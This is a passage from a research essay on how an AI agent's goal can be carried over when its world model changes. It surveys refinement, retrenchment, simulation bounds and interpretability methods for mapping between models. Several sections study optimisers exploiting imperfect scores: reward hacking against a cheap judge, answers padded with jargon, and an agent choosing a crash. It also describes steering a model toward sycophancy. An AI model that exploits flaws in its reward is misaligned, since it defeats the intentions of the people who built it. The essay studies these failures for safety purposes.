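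Two refinement mappings applied in sequence make another refinement mapping, but two natural refactorings may not make another natural refactoring. Suppose every red object in a training set is a cube and every blue one is an egg. The first model records only colour, and its reward counts red objects. If the agent first moves to a wider world where colour and shape vary separately, and then adds shape to its features, the reward still counts red objects. If it goes directly from the training model to the final one, the reward might count either red objects or cubes. Armstrong concludes that an agent should look for splintering directly from the training model, because a series of natural steps can hide an ambiguity.

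### Which relations should count

Generalised models and their morphisms form a category, a mathematical structure made up of objects and the maps between them. Armstrong has written that he is not fully convinced of category theory as a tool. In the AXRP interview he says that he built the formalism so that one language could express any change of ontology, however strange, and that he doesn't know whether it is useful except as an aid to thinking. He expects to learn more from experiments.

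In 2022 a category theorist examined the formalism as a project for an AI safety course and concluded that Armstrong had not yet settled what the morphisms should be. One difficulty is that a relation only specifies which worlds are compatible, while the models also assign probabilities. For example, one model might give a room equal chances of being warm or cold, and another equal chances of being dry or humid. If all four combinations are compatible, the relation is the same whether warmth and dryness are independent or always occur together. The theorist suggested using the joint probabilities as the morphism, but noted that these may be hard to define when a model assigns probabilities to only some sets of worlds.

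The other difficulty is more serious when the old model was wrong. If two models disagree, it is unclear what makes a world in one compatible with a world in the other. Armstrong considered several weaker conditions for such cases, but the critic thought none captured the changes that matter, including an ordinary update on new evidence. Category theory can contribute little until someone specifies the morphisms. The critic still hoped that a good choice of morphisms would lead to theorems about when a method of updating models is safe or must fail.

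### Retrenchment

Verification researchers have also had to relate descriptions that do not match. Banach and Poppleton (1998), in *Retrenchment*, introduced a looser relative of refinement for this purpose. Retrenchment starts from the step condition of a forward simulation and adds two relations for each operation. The "within" relation limits the situations in which the condition applies. The "concedes" relation describes what may be true afterwards if the correspondence fails. The verifier has to prove that

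R(u, v) and W(i, j, u, v) and a concrete step from v to v′

together imply that some abstract step leads from u to a state u′ such that

R(u′, v′) or C(u′, v′, o, p; i, j, u, v).

R is the correspondence between states, W and C are the two new relations, i and j are the inputs, and o and p are the outputs.

Fraser and Banach's *Mechanized Support for Retrenchment* gives a small example. The abstract system adds two natural numbers of any size. The concrete system has an upper bound. If the sum is within the bound, it returns the sum and the signal TRUE. Otherwise it returns 0 and the signal FALSE. The "within" relation requires both systems to start with the same two numbers. The "concedes" relation requires the results to agree if the signal is TRUE and the concrete result to be 0 if it is FALSE. With a bound of 100, 60 + 30 gives 90 in both systems, while 60 + 70 gives 130 in the abstract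 system and 0 in the concrete one. No refinement relates the two systems, but the retrenchment describes how they differ.

Caloric theory has a similar retrenchment, in which R matches the caloric in each body with its thermal energy. Contact between a hot body and a cold one preserves R. For rubbing, the concession is that the total thermal energy exceeds the total caloric by the work done. This accurately records where the old theory fails. But the requirement for each step assumes that R held beforehand, so after a step that ends in the concession, the retrenchment guarantees nothing about later steps until something restores R.

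Retrenchment also does not guarantee in general that a property carries over. The verifier can choose any concession, including one that is always true, and then every concrete system passes. The method suits engineers who already understand both models and want to document the gap. *Model Based Engineering of Specifications by Retrenching Partial Requirements* (Banach and Poppleton, 2001) uses it to relate incompatible partial models of a telephone system to one consolidated model. An agent's designers could similarly record where the old model fails, but they would still have to decide how to evaluate the goal in those cases.

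### Translating properties between vocabularies

Compiler researchers have a method that shows what becomes of a property when a program is compiled. A compiler translates a program from a source language into a target language. The simplest definition of correctness is that the compiled program refines the source program, which makes sense only if the two languages describe runs in the same terms. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, instead use a relation ~ between source runs and target runs, which they call traces. A compiler is correct for ~ if, for every trace t of a compiled program, the source program has some trace s with s ~ t.

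The relation gives two translations of properties, where a property is a set of allowed traces:

τ(A) = {t : some s in A has s ~ t}

σ(B) = {s : every t with s ~ t is in B}.

τ takes a property of the source program and gives the strongest guarantee that any correct compiler provides for the compiled program. σ takes a property that someone wants of the compiled program and gives the weakest source property that ensures it. The two form a Galois connection, which means that τ(A) is contained in B exactly when A is contained in σ(B). Abate and colleagues prove that a compiler is correct for ~ if and only if compilation carries every source property A to τ(A), and also if and only if proving σ(B) of a source program is always enough to ensure B.

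Integer overflow is a small example. Suppose each program prints one number. The source language has every whole number from 0 up, while the machine counts to 255 and then starts again at 0. Let s ~ t when t is the remainder of s after division by 256.

| Proved of the source program | Guaranteed for the compiled program |
|---|---|
| The number is at most 100 | The number is at most 100 |
| The number is even | The number is even |
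| The number is at least 200 | Nothing (any number from 0 to 255) |
| The number is a multiple of 3 | Nothing |

Compilation preserves evenness because 256 is even, but it doesn't preserve divisibility by 3, since 258 is a multiple of 3 and the compiled program prints it as 2. In the other direction, to ensure that the compiled program prints at least 200, one must prove that the source program prints a number from 200 to 255, or from 456 to 511, and so on.

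The guarantee improves if the machine stops with an error instead of wrapping round. "At least 200" then becomes "at least 200, or an error", and a programmer can rule out the error by proving that the source number never exceeds 255. Running out of memory can't be ruled out this way, because the source language doesn't represent memory. Abate and colleagues show that the source property needed to exclude it is the empty set, which no program can satisfy. A safety team would have the same problem if it tried to prove something about radioactivity using only a model without neutrons.

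The closest parallel to a wrong old model is undefined behaviour, where a program in a language such as C does something the language standard gives no meaning to. CompCert, a verified C compiler, guarantees that the compiled program matches the source program up to that point, but after it the compiled program may do anything. So to prove that the compiled program never writes to the hard drive, one must prove both that the source program never does and that it never reaches undefined behaviour. Similarly, an agent could keep a "never" goal from its old model for plans that stay where that model is reliable, but it would need the new model to find out where that is.

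This method can also become trivial. If ~ relates every source trace to every target trace, every compiler counts as correct. The same is true, less obviously, if s ~ t means that some program produces s and its compiled version produces t, because the relation then records whatever the compiler does. A search that fits φ to an agent's two models could go wrong in the same way. Abate and colleagues recommend judging a relation by how it translates properties. A safety team could do this before trusting a map, by translating the goals it cares about and checking whether any translated goal allows every behavior.

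### Can an agent abandon its ontology at all?

A participant in a forum discussion of ontological crises objected that such a crisis cannot happen to the kind of agent people usually imagine. Suppose the designers write both the utility function and the prior (the probabilities the agent starts with) in one ontology. Evidence only moves probability among the hypotheses in the prior, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the prior is rich enough, the agent can express the new physics in the old terms. Otherwise, it becomes more and more confused. In both cases the utility function still applies without change, so φ seems unnecessary.

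The premise about evidence is correct, but such an agent can still miss its goal. Suppose the cylinder again holds one litre of helium at 300 kelvin, and the agent knows only the ideal gas law and has only a pressure gauge. The gauge reads 25.5 bar. The agent has no hypothesis in which gases differ, so it infers a temperature of 307 kelvin and cools the cylinder to reach 300, stopping when the gauge reads 24.9. The agent is then confident that the helium is at 300 kelvin, but it is at about 293. The result is seven degrees off even though the agent's goal was well defined throughout. The diamond agent that allowed only classical atoms, and so believed in an enormous computer, is an example of the richer prior.

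The objection therefore shows that an agent can keep a well-defined goal, but not that the goal still means what the designers intended. The participant who raised the objection conceded this. De Blanc also took seriously the question of which sorts of agents undergo ontological crises and why anyone might want to build them.

It is also unclear how much we learn about real systems by assuming a fixed ontology. We can describe almost any learning system this way, even a neural network whose internal features shift during training, by counting every change as a change in its probabilities or parameters. But the designers had only some of the system's possible hypotheses in mind when they wrote the goal, so they still need a way to map the other hypotheses to those.

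Armstrong also notes that when AIXI switches from classical to quantum physics, nothing in its algorithm marks the change as unusual, so it would never stop to ask what its designers meant.

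## How much does a small error in the map cost?

At 25 litres, the ideal gas law was accurate to within half a percent for all three gases, an error most engineers would accept. Whether an agent's designers can accept a similar error in φ depends on how long the agent acts and how hard it searches for high scores. Researchers in reinforcement learning and control theory have developed graded versions of simulation that help answer this.

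### Models that almost match

A Markov decision process (MDP) combines a world model, in which the agent can see the current state, with a reward for each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value. A policy's value is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t for some discount γ below 1.

Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, start from an exact map. An MDP homomorphism sends the states of a detailed process to the states of a simpler one, under the same probability condition as φ in a probabilistic simulation. It also maps actions and preserves rewards, so if the simpler process is the old model with reward U, the detailed process must have reward U∘φ. Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, in *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning*, define maps between MDPs using the same composition. The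 action map can depend on the state, so in a grid with mirror symmetry, "east" in one cell can correspond to "north" in its mirror image. The best policy in the simpler process then gives a best policy in the detailed one.

Few real problems meet these conditions. In Ravindran and Barto's example, "east" succeeds with probability 0.9 and its mirror image "north" with probability 0.8. They still merge the two actions and give the merged action the average of the two probabilities. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) also uses approximate homomorphisms, because exact equality rarely holds in an environment with randomness.

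Bisimulation is just as strict. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe two states that lead to a rewarding state with slightly different probabilities. Say these are 0.50 and 0.51, and the rewarding state pays 1 at every step for ever while the alternative pays nothing. The two states are not bisimilar, although any sensible planner would treat them alike. Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a distance:

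d(s, t) = max over actions a of [(1 − γ)·|r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ·K(P(s, a), P(t, a))].

Here r is the reward, and P(s, a) is the distribution over next states. K is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Bisimilar states are exactly those at distance zero, and the best achievable values of s and t differ by at most d(s, t)/(1 − γ). In the example with γ = 0.99, a hundredth of the probability has to move a distance of 1, so d is 0.0099 and the values differ by at most 0.99 out of a possible 100. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) define a similar metric that can also match actions with different names, as MDP homomorphisms do.

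Control engineers work with continuous quantities such as temperature, and two models of these rarely agree exactly. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) keeps the step condition of an ordinary simulation but only requires the observations of related states to be within a distance δ of each other. A safety property then still holds in the new model if the old model stays more than δ away from unsafe values. If the room never exceeds 29.5 degrees in the old model and δ is 0.4, it never exceeds 29.9 degrees in the new one, however long the run. Such a relation is difficult to find because the bound δ has to hold at every step, and small errors often build up.

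### A bound on the loss

We can calculate how fast errors in the probabilities build up. Suppose U∘φ is the reward in the new model, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no value exceeds Vmax = 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that the policy chooses actions using only φ(s), so it can be used in both models, and that for every new state s and action, the old model's next-state probabilities from φ(s) differ from the new model's, mapped through φ, by at most ε in L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences).

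Let Δ be the largest gap, over all new states s, between the policy's value at s in the new model and its value at φ(s) in the old one. The first reward is U(φ(s)) in both models, so the gap comes entirely from later steps. At most ε/2 of the probability goes to the wrong old state, because the L1 distance counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. This costs at most (ε/2)·Vmax. Where the next states do correspond, their values can still differ by up to Δ. Discounting both parts by γ gives

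Δ ≤ γ·(ε/2)·Vmax + γ·Δ, and therefore Δ ≤ γεVmax / (2(1 − γ)).

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, Vmax is 100 and the bound is 49.5. An error of half a percentage point in each step's prediction could therefore reduce the value by almost half of its maximum.

The real worst case is somewhat better. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this kind of derivation allows a fresh ε/2 of probability to go astray at every step, which soon adds up to more than all of it. They prove that the gap is at most

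1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

and construct a pair of models that reaches this limit. In the old model, the agent sits in a state that pays 1 at every step, which is worth 100. In the new model, each step carries a 0.005 chance of falling into a state that is worth nothing and has no way out. The L1 distance is 0.01, and the value drops to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or about 67. The agent loses about 33, and it has a 39 percent chance of falling within the first hundred steps.

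| ε | Simple bound | Worst case (Lobel and Parr) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 495 (more than the total) | 83.2 |

The last row is not an extreme case. If the old model predicts that a comfortable room stays comfortable with probability 0.9, and the true probability for the unevenly heated room is 0.85, ε is 0.1. To keep the loss below 1, ε would have to be at most about 0.0002.

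An agent that plans in the old model and acts in the new one can lose up to twice the bound, because the old model's estimates may be too high for the policy the agent chooses and too low for the best one. An agent that plans in the new model avoids this loss, and the bound then limits how wrong the old estimates can be, including any that a safety team relied on.

Actual losses may be much smaller. Ravindran and Barto note that the best policy depends only on how the values rank, so a rough model can still lead to it. When Ferns and colleagues merged similar states in a small grid, the errors were below their bounds, and the bounds became looser as γ grew.

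### Why a small average error is not enough

The bound requires ε to hold at every state and assumes that U∘φ is the right reward. If φ sends a bad new state to a good old one, the rewards in the two models can match exactly while the designers disagree with both. Lobel and Parr's formula also allows for a reward error. An error of 0.01 at every state reduces the agent's value by at most 1 out of 100, but an error of 1 at a single state can reduce it by the full 100 if the agent can reach that state and stay there.

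An agent that maximises U∘φ tends to seek out states that φ overrates and avoid states that φ underrates, so the errors don't cancel as they would for an agent that wanders at random. The pacing agent in the corridor sought out an overrated state when it collected full marks for "standing still" at the third location.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a small case in which a system can give three answers to a question.

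| Answer | How often the system gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between score and quality is about 0.88 over the answers the system normally gives, high enough to satisfy most people who checked it. But a system that maximises the score always gives answer C, the worst of the three.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a very small error rate in an agent's values can lead it to choose the worst outcome. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. With 20 switches there are just over a million settings, so an agent that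 was wrong only about the crash would pass a test that tolerated one error in a million. A φ whose only error was to map the crash to the best old state could do the same damage. Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous worlds, where the error can be an arbitrarily thin spike at the worst point.

These theorems show that such a value function exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues expect most natural value functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. We think that is plausible for a φ with random errors, but less so for one that a search has fitted to observations, since nothing in the search keeps errors away from states where U is high.

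An imperfect score can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that exceeds the true reward by the same constant everywhere. It ranks every option correctly, so optimising against it does no damage, however far the optimisation goes. The harm from an imperfect score depends on whether its errors affect the options that the search moves toward.

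### Experiments with imperfect scores

The closest recent experiments are on language models trained against imperfect scores for their answers. U∘φ is also an imperfect score, and an optimiser can exploit it in the same way, although the experiments do not involve a map between world models.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a cheap model as a judge to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, which costs 20 times as much to run, graded answers to a separate set of test questions. With an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell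 about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

The stronger judge is also a model and makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias could not make one curve fall while the other rises, but they concede that a bias that changes with the answers could. Their remedy is to drop a random part of the criteria at each step, so that no single flaw is rewarded every time. Dropping about half the criteria only reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4.

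The damage can also come early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning and tested it on 320 unseen cases. Accuracy fell by 0.43. The model newly failed 141 cases and newly solved 4, but its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. In a separate check on 84 cases, accuracy was 0.50 after 15 of the 476 training steps and 0.33 after 45.

More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth. They had it compare pairs of answers, up to 300,000 pairs, and trained smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to imitate its preferences. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

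√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its starting behaviour. The theory behind this is simple. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the data give no reason to prefer any other answer. If true rewards follow a normal distribution, even the best of 2M answers is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. That is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. If φ is fitted to examples, a similar limit probably applies to how much optimisation it can support, although nobody in this work tested that.

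### What a guarantee would have to cover

The bound protects an agent's goal only if the errors of φ are limited at every state the agent could reach under any policy it might choose. Testing φ on states from the agent's past behaviour is not enough, because a new policy may lead to other states. The set of reachable states also grows as the agent becomes more capable. A refinement proof also covers reachable states, which an invariant describes, but in that case the program's code fixes the set.

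Even a worst-case limit gives a weaker guarantee than a refinement proof, which holds for any number of steps. Suppose a team has proved that the room never exceeds 30 degrees in the old model, and φ has a worst-case ε of 0.01. The two models can follow matching paths for T steps with probability at least 0.995^T. The room in the new model therefore stays within 30 degrees for 100 steps with probability at least 61 percent, but for 1,000 steps the guaranteed probability is only 0.7 percent. Ravindran and Barto note that without discounting, the loss can be unlimited.

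Errors also add up when an agent changes models more than once. Refinement mappings can be chained without introducing error, but two maps that each have an ε of 0.01 can combine into a map with an ε of 0.02, which raises the worst-case loss in the table from 33 to 50. The precisions of Girard and Pappas's approximate simulations add in the same way.

A designer who cannot get a worst-case limit could restrict the search instead. Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, agents that choose at random from, say, the top 1 percent of plans instead of always taking the best one. This makes any given plan at most 100 times as likely as under a purely random choice. If one random plan in a million reaches a state that φ gets badly wrong, the agent picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. An average error rate is then informative, provided that the designers measured it on plans chosen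 at random in the same way. However, the agent gives up most of the advantage of the very best plans.

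## Can a map between trained models be found?

The old corridor had four states and the new one five, so a program could search for φ by adjusting 40 numbers. A trained neural network doesn't come with a list of states. Whatever it has learned about the world appears in its activations, the numbers each layer computes. A layer may have thousands of them, and nobody has labelled them. A φ for such a network would have to map its activations to states of the old model.

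Researchers who study the internals of networks have looked for such maps, mostly for other purposes. Some map a network onto a short human-written algorithm, and others map one network onto another.

### From activations to variables

Causal abstraction is the closest counterpart to a refinement mapping for neural networks. A researcher claims that a simple algorithm describes a network, and tests the claim by intervening on both, which means setting one part of each to a chosen value and letting the rest run as usual. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes causal abstraction as the common theory behind many methods of interpreting networks.

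The researcher first picks an alignment, which assigns to each variable of the algorithm a group of activations and a function that turns their values into a value of that variable. Let τ stand for these functions together. Like φ, τ runs from the detailed system to the coarse one. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every input x and every intervention i,

τ(L(x, i)) = H(τ(x), τ(i)),

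where L(x, i) is the result of running the network on x under the intervention i. This is Hoare's commuting condition with interventions in place of operations.

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate the condition with a small network that computes "p and q". The network takes 1 for true and 0 for false, and rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers. It answers "true" if the sum of the hidden numbers is above 1.8. It is correct for all four possible inputs.

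Suppose someone claims that the first hidden number stands for p. On the input (false, true), the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94. On (true, true), they are 0.60 and 1.28. The tester runs the network on (false, true) but replaces the first hidden number with the 0.60 from the other run. The algorithm, with p switched to true, answers "true". The network adds 0.60 and 0.94, gets 1.54, and answers "false", so the claim fails. But if the tester rotates the hidden numbers from both runs back by 20 degrees, replaces the first rotated number from (false, true) with the one from (true, true), and then undoes the rotation, the hidden numbers become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true". The network therefore represents p and q separately, along directions that each combine both neurons.

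Replacing a value with one from a run on another input is called an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

This network has a refinement mapping even without any rotation, because only four hidden states are reachable and a function can assign the right p and q to each. The swap produced a hidden state, (0.60, 0.94), that no input leads to. Causal abstraction is stricter in that it requires the network to hold p in a form that someone can change without disturbing q. It is weaker in that interchange intervention accuracy is an average over the inputs the tester tried, whereas a refinement proof covers every reachable step.

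### Distributed alignment search

In the tiny network, one could see which rotation to use. Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by training. Geiger and colleagues tried it on a task about four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if w equals x and y equals z, or if neither pair matches. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The method has four steps.

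1. Train a network on the task. This one had three layers and answered perfectly, even on objects that it had not met in training.
2. Write down a candidate algorithm. Here it computes whether w = x, then whether y = z, and then whether these two results agree.
3. Use the algorithm to label swaps. For example, take the base input (A, A, B, B) and the result for the left pair from (C, D, E, E). The left result becomes "unequal" while the right one stays "equal", so the answer should change to "false".
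4. Freeze the network and the algorithm, and use gradient descent to adjust only a rotation of one layer's activations. One block of the rotated numbers stands for the left result and another for the right. Training makes the swapped network's answers match the labels as often as possible.

The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for a network with 16 neurons in each layer, along with results for two methods that match variables to whole neurons. Chance would give a score of about 0.5.

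| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Brute-force search over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neuron alignment closest to the learned one | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The learned rotation finds both results in the first layer, where the other methods mostly miss them. By the second layer the network has probably combined them into the answer. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data. The test also distinguishes between algorithms that behave identically. An alternative algorithm, which remembers only which object w is and does all the comparing in the last step, solves the task just as well, but its accuracy on the test never rose much above chance.

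A second experiment used BERT, a language model that the team had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The search found a block of numbers that aligned perfectly with the variable "the first word entails the second". But a further rotation split this block into one part for each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The network was storing the two words, not the relation between them. This may be harmless for translating a goal, since a refinement mapping can likewise compute a train's position from axle counts, but a perfect score for a concept does not prove that the network represents the concept itself.

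Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. It failed in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, even though the network itself could not do the task. Larger networks contain more accidental structure that the search can use. Restricting the map to rotations limits how much it can use, and a later proof shows that the test becomes trivial if the map can be any function.

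### Stitching two language models together

An agent that replaces its world model needs a map between two learned models, and neither model comes with a short algorithm. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps between a smaller and a larger language model of the same family. The maps were affine, meaning that they multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant vector. The team trained a map in each direction together, penalising both the gap between the translated activations and the real ones and any failure of the two maps to undo each other. De Blanc likewise fitted φ and φ⁻¹ as a pair.

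To test a map, the team ran text through the first part of one model, used the map to translate the activations, and had a second model finish predicting the next word from them. The table shows how much the prediction error rose compared with running the second model alone.

| Models | Larger into smaller | Smaller into larger | Smaller to larger and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 17% | 27% | under 1% |
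| GPT-2, small and medium | 9% | 11% | under 1% |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 8% | 39% | under 1% |

If the larger model is the new one, φ corresponds to the first column. For Gemma, the 8 percent means that the smaller model assigns the correct next word about a fifth less probability than it would on its own. That is a good result for a single matrix, though well short of an exact correspondence.

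Activations from the small Gemma model can be mapped to the large one and back with almost no damage, as the last column shows, but the large model predicts much worse when it has to use the mapped activations. They keep the information, but partly in a form that the large model does not use. De Blanc offered a nearly lossless round trip as a sign that his maps were good, but these figures suggest that it is weak evidence that a map is a translation.

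Chen and colleagues also transferred probes, which comes closest to translating a goal. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations. The team trained probes on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model for eight yes-or-no classification tasks, then applied them to the 160-million-parameter model by first mapping its activations into the smaller model's activation space. The transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. If U is the original probe and φ is the map from the larger model's activations to the smaller model's, the transferred probe is U∘φ.

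*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits affine maps both ways between two models on neutral text and explains why the direction of the map matters. A probe measures a model's activations, so it moves to the new model through the map from new to old. A steering vector, which an experimenter adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, moves through the map from old to new. The two maps are not inverses of each other when the models have different numbers of activations. A goal measures states, so it should move through the map from new to old, as a probe does.

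Steering vectors transferred less evenly than probes. Chen and colleagues extracted vectors that make Gemma answer in a given language and moved them between the two sizes. The transferred vectors worked on average, but for some languages they did about as well as the receiving model's own vectors, and for others they had almost no effect. They worked better for more common languages. Results were weaker for instructions about answer format. Chen and colleagues note that both Lee and others and Oozeer and others had already used linear maps to move steering vectors between models of different sizes, including for safety purposes.

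The team then tested which features transfer. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to something recognisable. In the GPT-2 pair, features that respond to the form of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to subject matter, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings. A map from a larger model to a smaller one has to compress or discard these meanings, much as a map to the old atomic model discards neutrons. Most goals concern subject matter, so the uneven transfer of these features is a concern for carrying goals between models.

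All of these pairs share a tokenizer (the rule that cuts text into pieces) and training data, and the team fitted the maps only on general internet text. Later work has gone beyond a single family. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes a way to rebuild behavioural directions from several source models in a model not used to find them, using only that model's activations on a set of anchor inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on some concepts and tests it by steering other models on concepts left out of the fit. Testing on left-out concepts is sensible because a rotation could succeed on a concept only because it was fitted to it.

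*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used 3,000 ordinary photographs to fit maps between models that process both images and text, and used the maps to move directions for emotions from one model to another. The moved directions that were derived from text matched the receiving model's own directions poorly, with a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.29, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Steering with them still had the intended, selective effect. Since steering can work even when the map is rough, a successful steering test is not good evidence that φ can measure a concept accurately.

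### Translation without paired examples

Stitching is fitted on matching pairs, so both models must process the same text. De Blanc wanted a φ that depends only on the structure of the two models, which is harder to find. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this for text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, and embedding models place texts with similar meanings near each other.

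The vec2vec method receives a million embeddings from each of two models, computed from different texts, with no information about which ones correspond. It trains a translator in each direction under several constraints. A second network trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones should fail to do so. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original embedding. The similarities between pairs of texts should be the same before and after translation. When the researchers removed either of the last two constraints, the translator they tested no longer found any correct matches.

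The team scored each translator by translating a text's embedding and checking whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings from the other model belonged to the same text. Across the 20 ordered pairs of the five main text models, it did 82 to 100 percent of the time. Some pairs share an underlying architecture and already matched without translation, but pairs with different architectures also scored well.

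The training texts came from questions and Wikipedia passages. The next table follows one of the weaker pairs, from a model called GTR to one called E5, to other kinds of text. (There were only 800 tweets to choose from, so that row is easier.)

| Text | Average cosine similarity to the true embedding | Closest match is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages | 0.83 | 84% |
| Tweets | 0.80 | 53% |
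| Medical records | 0.82 | 1% |

The average similarity hardly changes, but the ability to tell one record from another almost disappears, so monitoring only the average would have missed the problem. Medical records are probably so alike that their embeddings lie close together, and an error that was harmless among varied texts is enough to confuse them. Some other pairs did much better on the records, with several above 50 percent.

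The method also needs a lot of data from both models. For one pair, 1 percent of matches were correct with 10,000 embeddings from the source model, and 81 percent were correct with 50,000. Translation into CLIP, a model trained partly on images, reached at most 35 percent. Training is unstable, so the team kept the best of several attempts, as de Blanc did with his ten runs.

### Concepts that only one model has

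Every method so far assumes that a concept in one model has some counterpart in the other, but some concepts, such as the ether, have none. A crosscoder could, in principle, detect these. It learns a single dictionary of concepts from the activations of both models. Each concept has one strength for a given text and a direction in each model. If its direction in one model has length zero, the concept seems to belong only to the other.

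Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model before and after it was trained as a chat assistant. With a standard crosscoder, 3,176 concepts appeared to exist only in the chat version, but most were false alarms. The crosscoder's training penalises long directions, so it can shrink a concept's direction in the original model to zero when the concept is present but weak. The crosscoder can also represent a concept in the original model through a combination of other dictionary entries, which makes the concept look new in the chat model. Limiting how many concepts may be active at once, instead of penalising length, removed most of the false alarms. The remaining concepts were plausible additions for an assistant, such as noticing that a user has stated something false, or several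 distinct triggers for refusing a request.

A false alarm of this sort would lead an agent in an ontological crisis to conclude that a concept in its goal had no counterpart in one of its models. The agent would then abandon or rewrite a goal that it could have translated.

The team also measured how much of the difference in behaviour the dictionary captured. They took the original model's activations, added the chat model's version of the concepts, and let the chat model finish the computation. This closed 78 percent of the gap, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, over the first nine words or word pieces of a response, but only 59 percent over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the dictionary did. Minder and colleagues add that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept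 from an old one that has started to respond to different texts. The carbon-14 case requires that distinction, because the old word survives and the question is what it now covers.

Chat training changes a model only modestly. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for concepts specific to each model, because ordinary crosscoders favour shared ones. The model-specific concepts included one in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or suppressing the Qwen concept changed Qwen's answers on politically sensitive topics.

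They tested the shared part of the dictionary by translating a direction that makes Llama sycophantic into one for Qwen. They found the shared concepts most similar to the Llama direction and combined Qwen's versions of those concepts into a new direction, which made Qwen's answers sycophantic in much the same way. The original direction was not itself a dictionary entry, since its closest match had a cosine similarity of only 0.38.

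Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked the private concepts by fitting a separate linear map between the models, moving each concept through it, and having another language model judge whether steering with the result produced the same behaviour in both. The concepts from the reserved parts of the dictionary more often failed to transfer. In tests on artificial data with known answers, the reserved design usually found more of the private concepts but also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider that a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a concept is worse, but translating goals might call for the opposite. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), however, compared two kinds of language model architecture and found no clear separation into concepts private to one model, concepts private to the other and shared ones.

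### When a translation has to exist

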